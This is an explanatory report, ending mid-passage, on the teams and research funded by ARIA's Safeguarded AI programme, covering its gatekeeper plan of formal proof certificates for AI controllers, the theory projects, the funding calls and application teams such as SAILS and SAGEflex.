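# Research teams and leads funded under ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

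## What the programme set out to fund

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research and development in the United Kingdom. It pays outside teams to work on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA compared these guarantees, on an early *Safeguarded AI* page, with the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as "davidad", designed the programme and directed it from its launch in 2024. His successor, Nora Ammann, gives the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date in *Safeguarded AI*, its statement of aims as revised in May 2026.

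### How ARIA chooses and pays its teams

Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. For each programme, a Programme Director writes a "thesis" that sets out a technical goal and the kinds of work that might reach it. ARIA then opens calls for proposals on separate parts of the work. Universities, companies, charities and individuals can apply. ARIA calls each person or team it funds a "Creator". Creators in a programme form a coordinated portfolio, as ARIA explained in *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), while holders of its smaller "seed" grants pursue single speculative ideas with less structure.

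ARIA planned to coordinate the teams closely. Its first call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was for theory projects and required applicants to name a problem and say what would count as solving it. A team that wanted to switch problems midway had to discuss it with the Programme Director. Twice a year, teams would say in a confidential survey how collaborative the others were, and ARIA would look at whether teams were using each other's results.

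Most of the early calls covered only a first phase, and a first-phase award did not guarantee a second. For applications and machine learning, ARIA planned to start several teams on a smaller sum, review their work, and then put more money into fewer teams. For theory and social questions, it budgeted less for the second phase than for the first.

### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the weakness of testing. A developer can put a large set of questions to an AI model and count the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer reveals a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about questions that nobody asked. Skilled people who try to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming") run into the same limit, since they cannot try everything. Dalrymple wanted a statement of this form instead:

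$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p$$

Here C is one set of conditions in which the system might have to work, I is the infinite family of plausible conditions, and p is the risk people have agreed to accept. A proof can cover an infinite family of conditions, which no amount of testing can do.

Formal verification means proving that a program or system has a stated property, rather than testing it on examples. Computer scientists have done this for small critical programs, but only with great effort. ARIA's later call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), puts the effort for seL4, a 9,300-line operating-system core, at about 27 person-years. Dalrymple wanted something harder, a proof about a neural network acting on the physical world, and he bet that the most capable AI models could do most of the work.

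One of his candidate applications is balancing an electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand from moment to moment. Batteries and renewable power make that more complex. Learning systems could help, but the research group PSAL Oxford reports in *ARIA SAGEflex* that grid operators have not adopted one promising kind, in which many learning agents coordinate, because it lacks safety guarantees.

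Under the plan, the work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world can behave, including what is uncertain. Grid engineers would write it with AI systems that can extract data and equations from spreadsheets, measurements and scientific papers. It would cover the lines, power stations, batteries and customers, as well as what a controller can observe and do. Some uncertainties would be expressed as probabilities, such as the chance that cloud cuts solar output by a fifth within ten minutes. Where nobody can defend a single number, as with how many households will plug in a car at six o'clock next winter, the model would use a range of possibilities. People would review every change, much as they do with software.

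The same people and AI systems then write a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. For the grid, it might cap the probability of a blackout on any one day at one in 10,000. Dalrymple's own example is subtler, because it counts only harm that the AI causes. Slightly simplified, it reads:

$$P_{\omega}\Big(\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}_v(\text{AI controller},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}_v(\text{do nothing},\omega)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

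ω stands for one way chance events could turn out, and v stands for a person. So the probability of harm to someone who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing must stay below one in 10,000.

Training of the controller starts only at this stage. A loop much like reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, produces the controller, a neural network that decides which batteries to charge and which power stations to turn up. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If it finds a counterexample, such as a windless evening on which the controller overloads a line, that case is added to the training data.

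A successful search ends in a proof certificate, a record that a computer can check quickly. Dalrymple lists many kinds. One of them, the supermartingale, gives an idea of how a short record can cover infinitely many situations. Suppose that the AI finds a function V that assigns every state of the grid a number, never below zero. V is at most 1 at the start of the day and at least 10,000 in any blackout, and under this controller its expected value never rises from one moment to the next. Standard probability theory then gives

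$$P(\text{blackout}) \le \frac{V(\text{start})}{10{,}000} \le 10^{-4}.$$

Finding such a V may take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less work, and the check is the same whoever or whatever found it. The plan depends on this difference. Dalrymple wanted a checker simple enough for people to verify, so that nobody would have to trust the AI that searched for V.

The last element is the gatekeeper, which lets the AI act only where a valid certificate covers its behaviour. Dalrymple also uses the word for the whole workflow. People still make the final decision to deploy. Once the grid controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. Dalrymple also points to a design that checks every action in advance. For example, before the AI empties a battery, a fast verifier must show that a backup controller could still return the grid to a stable state afterwards.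 If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over.

### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to the plan is that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. The plan's supporters accept this premise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes a certificate showing that an AI satisfies its specification "relative to the world model". If the grid model omits the fact that one make of solar equipment switches off when the frequency dips, a certified controller can still black out a city.

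The specification can also fail even if the model is perfect. A cap on the chance of a grid-wide collapse would still allow a controller to cut off the same district every evening. Dalrymple's careful formula can fail too. If its "do nothing" case means that nobody balances the grid, everyone loses power in that case, and even a terrible controller passes by comparison. The formula would have to compare the controller with the grid under its present operators.

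Dalrymple's thesis narrows this gap but doesn't close it. He insists on a modelling language that people can read because teams of people must audit the world model. The model should also represent uncertainty. In its theory call, ARIA asks for descriptions that define a whole class of probabilistic models, and the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class. An engineer who is unsure how the solar equipment behaves can therefore include both possibilities. The run-time monitor is meant to detect when the world no longer matches the model. Dalrymple would also start with problems that science already understands, where the difficulty comes mostly from the number of parts involved.

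These replies address errors in the world model better than errors in the specification. A wide class of models covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to include, and widening the class makes a proof harder to find and may force the controller to be more cautious. A monitor can flag frequency readings that do not fit the model, but it cannot flag the district left out of the specification, because the grid is still behaving as the model predicts. In that case, the plan depends on who writes the specification and whether they revise it when it falls short. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA acknowledged that a specification may be incomplete and set aside money for an independent team of attackers.

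### The technical areas

Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas (TAs) and aimed each at a particular doubt.

TA1 was a response to people who think that safety in the real world can't be formally specified. TA1.1, the theory part, was to supply a mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates, in which every expression had an exact meaning. The language had to combine different kinds of description in one model, such as the differential equations engineers use for power lines and the Markov processes they use for random failures. ARIA wanted the theory teams to end up with a single definition, about as long as a dissertation. TA1.2 was the software platform that would store the models, track changes to them and check proofs. TA1.3 covered the interfaces through which a grid engineer with no training in formal mathematics could write a model, or review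 one that an AI assistant had drafted. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the joint call for TA1.2 and TA1.3, asks mainly for software developers. Everything in TA1 was to be open source, partly because Dalrymple hoped that rival AI developers would one day use it to check each other's certificates.

TA1.4 covered social questions, such as who decides that a one-in-10,000 risk of a blackout is acceptable and what happens when the people affected disagree. In its official notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asks for methods of public deliberation, bargaining rules for when interests conflict, and ways to keep the organisations that build such systems accountable. Dalrymple first placed this work in the machine learning area, but moved it to TA1 in a later 2024 version of *Safeguarded AI* because he expected several academic groups to do it in the open.

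The old TA2, which covered machine learning, was meant to train AI systems to help write world models, search for proofs and produce controllers. It faced doubts about whether AI with provable safety could compete economically. ARIA wanted one institution with strong security for TA2, because Dalrymple thought the same techniques could make AI easier to misuse. The final call, ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), describes a secure facility that keeps the most capable AI contained and uses it to produce narrower applications with guarantees.

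The old TA3, applications, was meant to test whether anyone would use the programme's results. In its first phase, teams were to write models and specifications by hand for some real field and build test problems that ranged from easy to hard. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the August call for this area, sets a stretch goal of an operator relying on such a system in daily work by 2028. ARIA had planned to open this area last but moved it up to second so that users' needs could shape the tools. It excluded verified software from the call because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable, but turned to that field in 2026.

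Dalrymple also had a strategic reason to care about adoption. His thesis models two rival AI developers, each of which either limits itself to AI with guarantees or races ahead without them. If the programme succeeds, each developer expects a payoff of 0.66 if both hold back and 0.28 if both race. If only one holds back, it expects 0.08 and the racer expects 0.51. Holding back is therefore the best response to a rival that also holds back, but only if safe AI arrives soon enough and earns enough in the meantime. The payoffs depend on assumptions, including a 50% chance of disaster from ordinary AI development, which Dalrymple chose as a "minimally confident" value rather than estimating it from evidence.

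### The calls

The dates, sums and targets in the table come from ARIA's calls and their official notices, including the calls for TA1.4 (ARIA, 2024) and the first phase of the old TA2 (ARIA, 2025). The figures for how many were chosen come from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages on the theory teams, the TA1.4 teams, its past calls and the current programme, and, for the old TA3, from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

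| Call opened | Technical area | Sum offered | Teams sought | Teams chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | TA1.1 theory | up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 | 22 |
| 7 August 2024 | Old TA3 applications, Phase 1 | £5.4m | about 10 | 9 |
| 15 October 2024 | TA1.4 social questions, Phase 1 | £3.4m | 2–6 | 6 |
| 11 February 2025 | TA1.2 platform and TA1.3 interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | see the section on the software platform |
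| 2 April 2025 | Old TA2 machine learning, Phase 1 | £1m | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| 25 June 2025 (planned date) | Old TA2 machine learning, Phase 2 | £18m | 1 | none |
| 20 May 2026 | New TA2 applications: cybersecurity | £20m | 3–6 to build, 1 to attack | 8 projects, with £22m |

ARIA reopened the cybersecurity call on 4 September 2026 and now reviews proposals every quarter, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

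ARIA had also planned second phases for theory (£1.9m), social questions (£1m) and the old TA3 (a little over £8m). Together with the 2024 and 2025 calls, these bring the total to about £57m, nearly the whole budget. A third of that total was for the old TA2, most of it in a single £18m award. ARIA stopped the selection process for that award in November 2025, as it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA said the bulk of the plan depended on theory, which had less than a tenth of the money. It divided the first £3.5m for theory among more projects than it had set out to fund.

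## The 22 theory projects chosen in 2024

The theory teams had to design a common language for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates, and the rest of the plan depended on it. Researchers who model the world in different ways are often unfamiliar with each other's concepts, and Dalrymple saw this as part of the problem. He asked for both a syntax (rules for building expressions and storing them as data) and a semantics (what each expression means mathematically).

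Dalrymple wanted the language to cover processes that may fail to produce a result, besides probabilities and ranges of possibilities. It should also be able to state that one model is a simplified version of another, and handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. When an engineer changed one component, only the affected part of a proof should need redoing. In the best case, Dalrymple thought, the result could matter as much as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, on which modern databases are based.

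The teams would work on separate problems until September 2025, and one lead author would then write the dissertation-length definition over the following year. ARIA does not appear to have published it. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still called the document "the intended output". *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, gives part of the explanation: David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to integrate the teams' formalisms, which "would be a huge job", but Dalrymple had recently changed the plan.

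### Who the teams are

Ten of the 22 projects are based on category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. The aims in the table summarise the descriptions Dalrymple's programme gave when it introduced the teams. The last column gives ARIA's label in 2026.

| Project | Lead and institution | Aim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification and certificates* | | | |
| SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs | Alessandro Abate, University of Oxford | Certificates that are not tied to a single model or a fixed specification | Active |
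| ULTIMATE: Universal Stochastic Modelling, Verification and Synthesis Framework | Radu Calinescu, University of York | One framework for building and checking many kinds of probabilistic model | Active |
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham | Certificates for requirements about the order and recurrence of events | Active |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, University of Southampton and Heriot-Watt University; Robert Atkey, University of Strathclyde | A logic that connects specifications of neural networks with those of the physical systems around them | Active |
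| Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd | Verification algorithms that borrow from quantum simulation | Closed |
| Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, University of Kent | A programming language whose type checker enforces cost bounds | Active |
| Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell University | A program logic that covers randomness and concurrency | Closed |
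| *Category theory* | | | |
| Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams | Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Complete sets of rules for diagrams of random processes | Closed |
| String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic | Paweł Sobociński, Tallinn University of Technology | Graphical specification languages for probability | Active |
| Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI | Sam Staton, University of Oxford | Bounds on probabilities that nobody knows exactly, and version control for models | Active |
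| Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | A framework for assembling and auditing world models | Active |
| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci, independent | A way to classify and connect specification languages | Active |
| Profunctors: A Unified Semantics for Safeguarded AI | Nicola Gambino, University of Manchester | Theory of profunctors, which generalise relations from sets to categories | Active |
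| Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics | Filippo Bonchi, University of Pisa | Measures of how far apart the behaviour of two systems can be | Active |
| Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets | Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn University of Technology | Diagrams for systems that switch between modes of operation | Active |
| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, GLAIVE | A programming language that expresses categorical structures directly | Closed |
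| Philosophical Applied Category Theory | David Corfield, independent | Conceptual work on modal logic, types and causality | Active |
| *Other approaches to modelling and learning* | | | |
| Safety: Core Representation Underlying Safeguarded AI | Ohad Kammar, University of Edinburgh | A core calculus for random processes into which other formalisms can be translated | Closed |
| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER | Guarantees for learners whose hypotheses describe only part of the world | Closed |
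| A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models | Fernando Rosas, University of Sussex | Choosing the level of detail that keeps a simulation both accurate and cheap | Active |
| Event Structures as World Models | Alex Kavvos, University of Bristol | Logics in which a change of state carries evidence | Active |
| Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes | Nobuko Yoshida, University of Oxford | Types that make components follow a communication protocol | Closed |

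Fifteen projects are active and seven are closed. The first grants covered work only until September 2025, so a closed project may have finished its funded work rather than failed.

Most awards went to university researchers, but Corfield and Capucci applied as independent researchers, and four small organisations also won awards: Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and the company Hashberg. Some teams share members. Abate works on Giacobbe's project, Giacobbe joined Gogioso's, and Capucci leads his own team and is also on Komendantskaya and Atkey's. Giacobbe later won a second award, for an application to privacy.

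### Certificates for events that unfold over time

Giacobbe's project starts from the supermartingale, the function V that bounded the chance of a blackout in the grid example. A smaller example can be solved in full. A marker starts at 0 on the integers and, at each step, moves up by 1 with probability 1/3 or down by 1 with probability 2/3. Position 10 is unsafe, and the problem is to find the chance that the marker ever reaches it.

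Simulation can only suggest an answer, because every simulated walk has to stop somewhere. Take instead the function

$$V(x) = 2^{\,x-10}.$$

One step up doubles V and one step down halves it, so its expected value after a step from any position x is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2V(x) + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 V(x) = V(x).$$

V is never negative, it equals 1 at position 10, and on average it does not rise. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use the general rule that then applies: the chance of ever reaching the unsafe region is at most the starting value of V. Here

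$$P(\text{ever reaching } 10) \le V(0) = 2^{-10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

The bound holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts a fair game with 1/1024 of a pound has at most a 1 in 1024 chance of ending up with a whole pound. If the chance were higher, the game would pay out more on average than it took in. In this example the bound is exact, because a walk that never reaches 10 drifts down for ever and V shrinks towards zero.

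"Never reach 10" is among the simplest requirements. An operator may also want power to return after every fault, or a reserve to recover without first falling below some minimum. Temporal logic can express such requirements using "always", "eventually" and "until". A requirement like "infinitely often" is difficult because no finite stretch of behaviour can show whether it is met.

Shortly before the ARIA award, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) found a way to deal with this in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*. They break a requirement into pairs of regions, A and B, and for each pair, the system must either visit A only finitely often or visit B infinitely often. The certificate is again a non-negative function V. Its expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount in A outside B, may rise by a limited amount in B, and must not rise anywhere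 else. Because V can't go below zero, a system that keeps returning to A must also keep returning to B, where V can rise again.

The paper's example is a process that starts at 0 and flips a coin once, then either counts up through the positive numbers or runs down through the odd negative ones. The number must be even infinitely often or eventually stay negative. A is the set of numbers from zero up, and B is the set of even numbers. Setting V to 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones is enough. On the upward path, V drops to 0 after each odd number and returns to 1 after each even one. On the downward path, it stays at 1.

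That method proves only that a requirement holds with probability 1. The 2025 paper, which ARIA part-funded, adds bounds on the probability that it holds. It combines a bound like the 1/1024 above on the chance of ever leaving some region with a proof that the requirement is certain to hold if the system stays inside. For example, a gambler who starts with £10, and on each bet wins £1 with probability 0.51 or loses £1 with probability 0.49, has a chance of eventual ruin of about 0.6703. If the region stops just short of £50, the certificate shows that the chance is at least 0.62, and if it stops just short of £200, at least 0.6702. Abate and colleagues also prove that a good enough region always exists once the requirement is in a suitable form, so the bounds can in principle get as close to the true probability as desired.

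Finding certificates automatically is harder. For the same gambler, their prototype took about 9 seconds to find a lower bound of 0.380 with simple polynomials, and 88 seconds to reach 0.621 with more complicated ones. It can also choose a controller and its certificate together, and in one test it took 13 seconds to find settings under which the gambler reaches £100 before dropping below £10 with probability at least 0.95. But these are toy problems with very few variables, and Abate and colleagues acknowledge that seeking tighter bounds is "often impractical". A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) presented another certificate for the same class of requirements, with a prototype that also ran on random walks.

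### Building a large model from small ones

A national grid has too many variables to search for V directly. An alternative is to model and certify the parts, then join the results. Myers's project is to define "join" so that this works.

In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) begin by separating a system from its interface. For a battery, the interface might be the voltage and power at its terminals, since the rest of the grid interacts with the battery only through these. A wiring pattern then specifies how several interfaces connect, and applying the pattern to actual systems produces a larger system with its own interface.

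Earlier theories could do that, but they were weaker on the other way systems relate, where one is a simplification, a simulation or a part of another. Libkind and Myers call these relations maps, and want to use them even between systems with different interfaces. They use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow between its objects instead of an ordinary category's one, and squares that record when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. One kind of arrow represents interactions and the other represents maps.

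Suppose, then, that S₁ and S₂ are detailed models of a battery and a substation, and T₁ and T₂ are simpler versions of them. Let w be the wiring of the detailed models and w′ the wiring of the simple ones. If there are maps from each S to its T, and a square shows that these maps are compatible with the wiring, the theory supplies a map between the assembled systems:

$$w(S_1, S_2) \longrightarrow w'(T_1, T_2).$$

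So an engineer who has justified each simplification, and checked that they fit together, does not have to justify the simplified grid from scratch. Libkind and Myers give recipes for doing this with differential equations, Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places, often used for flows of goods) and decision processes with hidden states. People who use these models don't have to settle on one notion of a system.

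The theory cannot derive every property of a system from its parts. For example, two stable devices can start to oscillate when connected. Libkind and Myers accept that the theory can often derive only some of a composite system's behaviour, and that the rest needs separate study. Their next step is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the battery meets its guarantee as long as the substation meets its own, and the theory gives the conditions under which such guarantees can be combined. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to Lyapunov functions, which are the non-random counterparts of supermartingales and which engineers use to prove that a system is stable.

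### Drawing probability

The parts also have to handle chance. String diagrams are a notation for this in which boxes stand for processes, which can be random, and wires carry values between them. Each diagram has an exact meaning, and a proof consists of redrawing a diagram according to fixed rules. Zanasi's project aimed to find complete sets of rules, meaning sets that can turn any diagram into any other with the same meaning. Sobociński's project aimed to add logic to the notation so that people could also write specifications as diagrams.

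Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025), in *Order in Partial Markov Categories*, build their diagrams with three basic operations on wires. One copies a value, one discards it, and one compares two values and lets the process continue only if they agree. Comparison makes it possible to learn from evidence. Suppose a power line is faulty with probability 0.1, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the line is faulty and 0.2 if it is not. The diagram copies the state of the line, sends one copy to the output and the other into the alarm, and compares the alarm's result with what the operator heard. If the operator heard the alarm, the surviving cases have weights of 0.09 (faulty) and 0.18 (not faulty). Dividing by their total, 0.27, gives a probability of 1/3 that the line is faulty.

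The same numbers illustrate one of the paper's theorems. Before the operator heard anything, the chance of an alarm was 0.27. With the updated belief, the chance that a second, independent alarm of the same kind would sound is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0.2 \approx 0.43.$$

Evidence makes more of the same evidence more likely, or at least no less likely. Di Lavore and colleagues derive this familiar fact about probability from the rules for diagrams, under stated assumptions and without numbers. They also prove that the processes in any theory of this type have a natural ordering, and that connecting diagrams preserves it. If one box ranks below another, any diagram containing the first ranks below the same diagram containing the second. The ordering matters here because safety claims are inequalities ("at most one in 10,000"), and a language for them needs rules for inequalities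 as well as equations.

The general results apply to tables of probabilities, to continuous quantities, and to relations that list possible outcomes without their probabilities. Staton's team took on the further problem of combining probabilities with such relations in one model. Di Lavore and Román belong to that team, so their work with Sobociński is also an example of the collaboration between teams that ARIA had said it would look for.

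### Learning what could happen

Kosoy's project is about learning a world model when part of the world has no reliable probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses a car as its main example. Physics limits where the car can be a moment from now, but the driver may do anything within those limits. A learner should pick up the physics without making assumptions about the driver's habits.

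So the learner predicts a set of outcomes instead of one. If x is the situation, α the predicted set, y what actually happens, and h*(x) the set of outcomes that the true rule allows, the prediction is correct when

$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

A learner is overconfident if its predictions leave out what actually happens, and underconfident if they include something impossible, such as a parked car reaching motorway speed within a second. The second condition stops the learner from avoiding overconfidence by predicting that anything might happen.

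Kosoy proves that every class of candidate rules falls into one of three cases. Over N predictions, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N, so that its worst-case error rate does not fall with more predictions. In the second case, a million predictions would mean roughly a thousand mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

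Even in the best case, the learner can make many mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 switches, each of which may show 0 or 1, except for one unknown switch that can only show 1. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" at the special switch, it makes a mistake but isn't told. If it predicts "only 1" at another switch and sees a 0, it rules out just one of the 1,000 candidate rules. It can be forced to make 999 mistakes this way. In ordinary online learning, where each situation has a single right answer, a learner with 1,000 candidates need never make more than ten mistakes. Kosoy's results also assume that the true rule is among the candidates. A world model has the same weakness when nobody thought of the faulty solar equipment.

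ARIA lists the project as closed, but the paper later appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, according to a reference in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). It is part of a wider research programme that Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the learner aims for the best reward it can guarantee against the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea and reports an advantage over standard methods.

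### Will engineers be able to use it?

Mathematics this abstract may not turn into tools. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) reports that the AI company Symbolica raised another $30 million after turning towards category theory and hired several specialists. Its founder, who was "never fully sold" on the approach, then fired some of them. That dispute was about direction, so it is weak evidence on whether the mathematics works. The unfinished definition is a stronger reason for doubt. Dalrymple had expected a cohesive solution to emerge from the separate projects, but two years later ARIA was still describing it in the future tense. ARIA's revised plan, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, describes the foundational work as "long-horizon technical bets".

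The leads have different answers. Libkind and Myers argue that their work can be reused, because a result about composition, once proved, holds for every kind of model that fits the framework. Myers's project also promised data formats for storing models and operating on them. Giacobbe and Abate can point to programs that run. Outside researchers are developing some of what a user of their certificates would need, such as a warning when the real system stops behaving as the certificate assumes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents the first general method for giving this warning, with a cap on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It leaves how the system should respond to an alarm for future work.

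The case for certificates is stronger so far, because anyone can time the prototype and see where it performs poorly. The argument from reuse may matter more eventually, since nobody will certify a grid one variable at a time. But reuse requires software in which an engineer can join two models, and ARIA left that to other teams.

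## Teams for applications, social questions and machine learning, 2024 to 2025

While the theory teams were still working on their separate problems, ARIA funded nine teams to find out what a certified AI system would have to do in a drug supply chain or on a local electricity network. It funded six more to work on who decides what counts as safe, and then invited bids to run the machine learning.

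### The nine application teams

In its call for the old TA3, ARIA looked for fields where a lack of trust was holding back automation and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Each field also needed an existing method of making decisions, so that a team could measure whether its new method was better. ARIA invited product developers and the organisations that would use their products, such as network operators, which could supply data and describe their current practices. Teams would own what they built, whereas everything in TA1 was to be open source.

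| Project or field | Lead and partners | Decision to make safer |
|---|---|---|
| SAILS: Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management | Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, HASH | How to get medicines to the right place on time |
| SAGEflex: Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility | Thomas Morstyn, with Jakob Foerster, University of Oxford | When electric cars, heat pumps and batteries should use power |
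| BPAI: Towards Large-Scale Validation of Business Process Artificial Intelligence | Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, University of Oxford | How to automate the steps of a business process |
| SAFER-ADS: Towards Safety Assurance of Frontier AI for Automated Driving Systems | Simon Burton, University of York | How a driverless car interprets the road and responds |
| Transforming clinical trial design using safe and reliable AI | Lindus Health, with Yoshida's group at Oxford | How to design a clinical trial |
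| Drug manufacturing | University of Birmingham, with AstraZeneca | How to run the production of medicines |
| Ageing infrastructure | Mind Foundry, with the engineering firm WSP | How to look after old structures |
| Electricity grids | Dawei Qiu and Zhong Fan, University of Exeter | How to keep a grid stable |
| Mobile networks | Paul Patras, Net AI | How to run a network efficiently |

The last two rows are the least certain, and their descriptions come from the leads' other work. Qiu and Fan also work on GW4's *AI-Driven Digital Transformation for Sustainable Energy Network*, a project about stabilising the grid with distributed resources such as microgrids. Net AI makes software that predicts demand on mobile networks. VMware, whose platform ran that software in a demonstration, reported a 50% cut in the energy used by the radio part of a network.

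Some teams had a direct line to the theory. Yoshida held a theory award as well as a part in two application projects. Radu Calinescu, who leads the ULTIMATE theory project, also works on SAFER-ADS. The BPAI team planned to use PRISM, an established tool for checking probabilistic models, as the University of Oxford explained. In such a model, each step of a process leads to others with stated probabilities, and PRISM calculates the chance of a bad ending over every path, including paths that loop. Suppose that an AI system settles 90% of insurance claims correctly, gets 2% wrong and refers 8% to a person, who settles three quarters of those correctly and sends the rest back to the AI. If x is the chance that a claim ends badly, then

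$$x = 0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.25\,x, \qquad x \approx 0.0204.$$

A real process has thousands of such equations, and the hard part is to find the numbers that go into them.

Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, wanted an AI system that recommends good practice to trial designers, with guarantees that others can verify. The company hoped this would shorten trial set-up and reduce errors. A guarantee could reasonably cover whether a design recruits enough patients to detect an effect of a given size, but not whether the drug has that effect.

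### What SAILS learned from 80 interviews

HASH, a start-up operating since 2019, makes software that combines an organisation's records and documents into a single graph of what it knows and how it works. For SAILS, Vilkinsons, its chief executive, and Morinan, its chief technology officer, applied this to the supply of medicines. They interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes and an accompanying library. ARIA says they also identified and validated the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI, but it does not name those uses.

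The two leads' lessons about modelling are easier to assess. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons says that a supply chain may look like a 10-step process but really contain 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for escalating a problem. Company data is often messy and leaves out many of the decisions that shape how the system works, because experts know them but haven't written them down. Without the experts, he says, nobody can build a realistic simulation, let alone use one to test whether an AI system is safe.

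Vilkinsons also says that an AI system with 99% accuracy is good enough for a sales tool but not for a supply chain on which a hospital depends. His two sets of figures belong together. If an AI system handles every step, gets each one right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, then the chance that nothing goes wrong is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{for 10 steps, and}\quad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \quad\text{for 50.}$$

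For the longer process to go right 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. Real supply chains recover from many errors because somebody notices a missing pallet and phones the warehouse, but the simple chart also omits these recovery procedures. A world model based on the chart would therefore leave out many of the ways the supply chain can fail or recover, and a proof about the model would be little evidence about the hospital's stock.

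HASH found that much of the knowledge about the supply of medicines existed but that nobody had written it down, so an AI system that extracts models from spreadsheets and papers would miss it. This complicates ARIA's original plan, because the supply of medicines involves no unsolved science and so seems to be the kind of problem that Dalrymple wanted to start with. HASH sells software for capturing this kind of knowledge and has an interest in saying that it matters, but the claim is plausible, and 80 interviews are a fair amount of evidence for it.

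The team also met more ordinary obstacles. Morinan says that large organisations can be slow to change how they work and vary in their appetite for AI. Even inside the programme, people could take a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". By June 2026, HASH was running pilots and looking for partners in the chemical, defence and food industries as well as in medicine. It had also taken on part of the programme's user interface, which involves the same problem of extracting knowledge from experts.

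### Millions of small devices

SAGEflex deals with the electricity grid. Engineers understand the grid's physics well, but its scale makes it difficult to work with. A net-zero grid in Great Britain would include millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and small changes in when they run could free up as much energy as several big power stations, according to the University of Oxford. PSAL Oxford, Morstyn's laboratory, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that this sort of flexibility could save $270 billion on reinforcing networks worldwide by 2040.

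The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* explains that a grid operator cannot calculate a schedule for every device, because this would require too much computing and communication. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device instead has its own controller, and the controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together.

A small example (with invented numbers) shows why operators want guarantees first. Suppose that 200 homes share a transformer that can carry 500 kW, and that each home has a 7 kW car charger. Ignore everything else the homes use. If each charger runs a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the average load is 350 kW. The transformer overloads when 72 or more chargers run at once, and the chance of that at any given moment is

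$$P(X \ge 72) \approx 0.00035, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(200,\ 0.25),$$

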